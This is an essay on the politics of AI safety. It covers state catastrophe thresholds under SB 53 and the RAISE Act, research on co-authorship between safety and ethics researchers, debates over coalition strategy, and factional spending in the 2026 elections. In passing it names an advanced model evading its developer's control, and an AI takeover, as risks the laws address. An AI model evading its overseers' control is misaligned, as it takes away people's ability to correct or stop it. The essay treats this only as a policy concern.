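Legislators in California and New York defined catastrophe to include disasters far smaller than extinction. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The table compares the two thresholds with some that researchers have used.

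| Where the threshold comes from | People harmed | Or financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| O'Brien and colleagues' survey of research areas | More than 100 killed | More than $10 billion |
| Top level of harm in the Delphi study | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion |
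| Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis | At least 5 billion killed | None |

SB 53 covers incidents in which an advanced model helps someone make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The largest developers must publish how they manage these risks and report serious incidents to the state. They may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger.

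Under this definition, an AI system that escaped control would have caused a catastrophe whether it killed 60 people or everyone. People who fear extinction can support the law because the same precautions might prevent that too, while people who find extinction far-fetched can support it because 60 deaths are bad enough.

That definition of a catastrophe was probably not what got the law passed, however. In 2024 California's legislature approved an earlier bill, SB 1047, which also set a threshold far below extinction: mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and let the state sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The new bill changed the definition of a catastrophe much less than it changed companies' duties, which are mostly to disclose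 information.

The definition also leaves out many harms people in this debate care about. All the casualties or damage must come from a single incident, which excludes mass unemployment, biased decisions and the separate deaths of teenagers who confided in chatbots. The suffering of digital minds would not count either, and a nearly bloodless coup carried out with AI's help might not. The threshold therefore brings together people who worry about extinction, terrorism and cyberattacks, but offers much less to ethics researchers or to people who mainly fear that humans will use AI to seize power.

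A wider coalition formed to defend the states' freedom to pass such laws. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation, but 99 senators voted to remove it. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* credits popular opposition, expressed through figures such as Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, with persuading them. The coalition's members only had to agree on what Congress should not do, so they could leave open what the states should do. On 11 December Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* describes the backlash from other Republicans, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley. The right was therefore divided over state AI laws before many of the laws' effects were visible.

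### How rarely safety and ethics researchers write together

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied who writes papers with whom, a form of cooperation that takes more effort than signing a statement. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model judged relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of these papers contained only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both.

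They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1% joined two people from the same camp. The camps are similar in size, so the share would have been roughly 50% if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two camps. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each pair of a safety author and an ethics author, and 58.0% of these chains passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, 52.9% still passed through the same 1%. Most of the dependence on a few people therefore comes from a pattern normal in science, where a small number of prolific authors connect everybody else. Only about five percentage points come from the divide between safety and ethics. The distance between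 authors is better evidence of a divide, because chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

The labels are rough. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists, which doesn't fit well with the idea of two closed camps. But one ethics term in one paper was enough to make a safety author "mixed", so the 51% may overstate how many people work on both. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) contrasts stereotypes of the two sides with the more complicated views that people actually hold.

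*Mind the Gap!* traces the divide to two complaints. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Safety researchers say that calls for justice are often too vague for engineers to act on. Joint papers would not remove the first complaint, because it is about priorities. The second is easier to resolve, and the paper's three proposals mostly address it.

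One proposal is for shared benchmarks. A model might have to resist attempts to trick it into harmful behaviour and also treat different groups of people fairly, so both communities would have to face any trade-off between the two. Another proposal is for conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. A third is for each side to borrow the other's methods. Auditors could use interpretability tools to look for bias, and safety researchers who want AI to follow "human values" could use ethics researchers' methods for consulting the people affected. Nobody has yet tested whether any of this would bring the camps closer, but two people could build a benchmark together without agreeing on which half of it matters more.

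### One demand or many?

Yudkowsky and Soares want as many people as possible to unite behind a single demand, a ban on superintelligence. Some supporters have urged them to oppose AI art and robotic weapons as well, because a message against all AI would be simpler. They reject this idea in *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on their book's website. They want to attract people with every opinion on AI art, drones and self-driving cars, and they expect the coalition to fall apart if members must first agree on other issues. Their model is the Cold War, when each side thought the other was a terrible threat but both treated nuclear war as a different kind of danger. The two sides set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperated on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

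A simple calculation with invented numbers supports them. Suppose 70% of people favour each of five AI policies, and a person's opinion on one is unrelated to their opinion on the others. A coalition that requires members to support only one policy can recruit from 70% of the population, compared with 17% (0.7⁵) if it requires all five. The real loss would be smaller, because people who favour one kind of AI regulation tend to favour others.

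But the calculation counts people who would agree with a demand, many of whom would never act on it. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in Transformer, reports that a march in San Francisco the month before drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, says that talking about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will bring hundreds of people to a protest, but talking about extinction will not.

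Suppose each of five issues would move 10% of people to act, again independently. A campaign on one issue could then call on 10% of the population, and an alliance supporting all five could call on 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), as long as nobody left because of the other issues. A broad alliance may therefore be better for getting people to a protest, even though a narrow demand is better for collecting signatures.

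*We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the issues still belong together because both extinction and lesser harms come from companies that gain power while everyone else bears the risk. If that is right, slowing or stopping the companies building advanced AI would help people worried about either. One reader of Transformer disagreed, saying that unemployment is a problem of how society governs AI, not of whether anyone can control it. AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could still take everybody's job. A generous income for the unemployed would help with that but would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

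Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks a popular movement would do more harm than good. He argues that movements need stable demands, and the right demands in AI keep changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, would, he says, already have been out of date in 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. He therefore expects more attractive causes, such as hostility to big technology companies, to take over the movement.

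He also fears that politicians will dismiss real public concern once they learn that wealthy donors paid to organise some of it. He prefers small groups that each speak for a particular constituency, and cites Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Encode also co-sponsored SB 53, so this approach has succeeded at least once.

Leicht also warns that the public will blame everyone in AI safety for the worst acts of a few. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. According to Transformer, he had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Celia Ford, who wrote the Transformer article, draws the opposite lesson to Leicht. She thinks angry people are less likely to turn violent if they have an organisation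 to join, and notes that decades of climate activism did not produce a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

The choice of partners also matters. Some readers of Transformer worried that an alliance built mainly with left-wing organisers would make AI safety a partisan cause and leave the movement unable to influence the administration in power. A writer for Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, lists water, electricity and jobs as concerns on the right, and also sees a spiritual side to the conflict. The left shares some of these concerns about data centres and work, but the two sides might want very different laws.

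### When allies mean different things by one word

People sometimes call a group that shares an ambiguous word a conflationary alliance. "AI safety" can mean preventing extinction, protecting children from chatbots, or keeping terrorists from learning how to make a virus. An alliance of people with these concerns will look strong until someone has to write a bill. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, a campaigner for caution about AI sorts the sceptics' concerns into "two big buckets", immediate harms and existential threats. The campaigner says the current wave of state policy addresses immediate harms.

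The term "superintelligence" has a similar problem. Some people in the field find that when they explain it, listeners picture a more competent chatbot instead of a system that could outwit every government. This matters little if the aim is a modest law, but few people would accept drastic measures without understanding what they are meant to prevent. Such measures include limiting how many advanced chips a private person may own and negotiating a joint pause with China. Someone who thinks modest laws would help a lot should therefore care mainly about the size of the coalition, while someone who thinks only drastic measures would work should care more about what its members believe.

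### Does seeking influence cost trust?

Outsiders may distrust the AI safety community whatever message it chooses. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, calls the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to act in ways that increase its power, whatever their motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence inside governments and companies, hiring people who share the community's concerns, keeping research secret and recruiting students. Every group does some of this, but he thinks the AI safety community does more of it than most advocacy groups because its members feel great urgency and expect the rest of the world to act too late.

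Outsiders cannot easily tell whether someone wants power to save the world or for its own sake, so they tend to resist in both cases. Ngo sees this resistance in criticism of billionaire philanthropy, in ethics researchers' questions about whose values AI will follow, and in the movement for openly available AI. He recommends informing the public and helping to stop anyone from gaining too much power. He also advises people to give up the idea that it is their job to ensure a good outcome, because that idea leads them to try to control everyone who might spoil the plan.

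A later reviewer of the essay accepted its facts but rejected it as a guide to action. The reviewer thought American politics will polarise any subject voters care about, so AI safety will face hostility however modestly its supporters behave, and they will have to decide how much partisan conflict to accept in return for public attention. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Trump attacked the campaign for a slowdown, but not all his voters followed him. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and 17% of both Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters called it almost certain.

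Some activists, in turn, distrust industry. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US said that climate campaigners had learned not to trust industry or let it "set the narrative". For activists who think like him, the company heads' signatures in 2023 were a weakness of that coalition as well as a strength.

### The factions at the end of 2026

An older essay by Schneier, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, counted three factions. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts six: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR, describes a range of competing voices rather than two sides.

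Members of different factions can fear much the same thing and still want opposite policies. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compares essays by the leaders of several companies. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fear that a small group of gatekeepers will control AI, so they want companies to publish their models for anyone to run. Dario Amodei and others who want to slow the pace of AI development fear what people could do with powerful models that nobody can recall. A person whose main fear is a human takeover has reason to listen to both, because secrecy concentrates power, while open release could give a would-be dictator a dangerous tool.

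The balance of political spending has also shifted. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by investors and by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the fund received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. By Gage's count, funds aligned with the Tech Right spent $27.9 million on the November elections, while funds belonging to AI Safety and the AI Populists spent $44.4 million. The year before, the leading lobbying group for AI safety had been outspent more than 300 to one. Ngo expected conduct like this election spending to provoke resistance, and at least one reader of Transformer warned that money spent in contested primaries could put off potential allies.

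The populists did very well. Their two main funds opposed eleven candidates, and all eleven lost, though the funds may have chosen candidates who were likely to lose anyway. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and the industry lost 40. These victories support the view that everyday concerns win votes, and they fit Leicht's prediction about which causes would become prominent. A town that refuses a data centre may protect its water and electricity, but the company can build elsewhere and train the same model.
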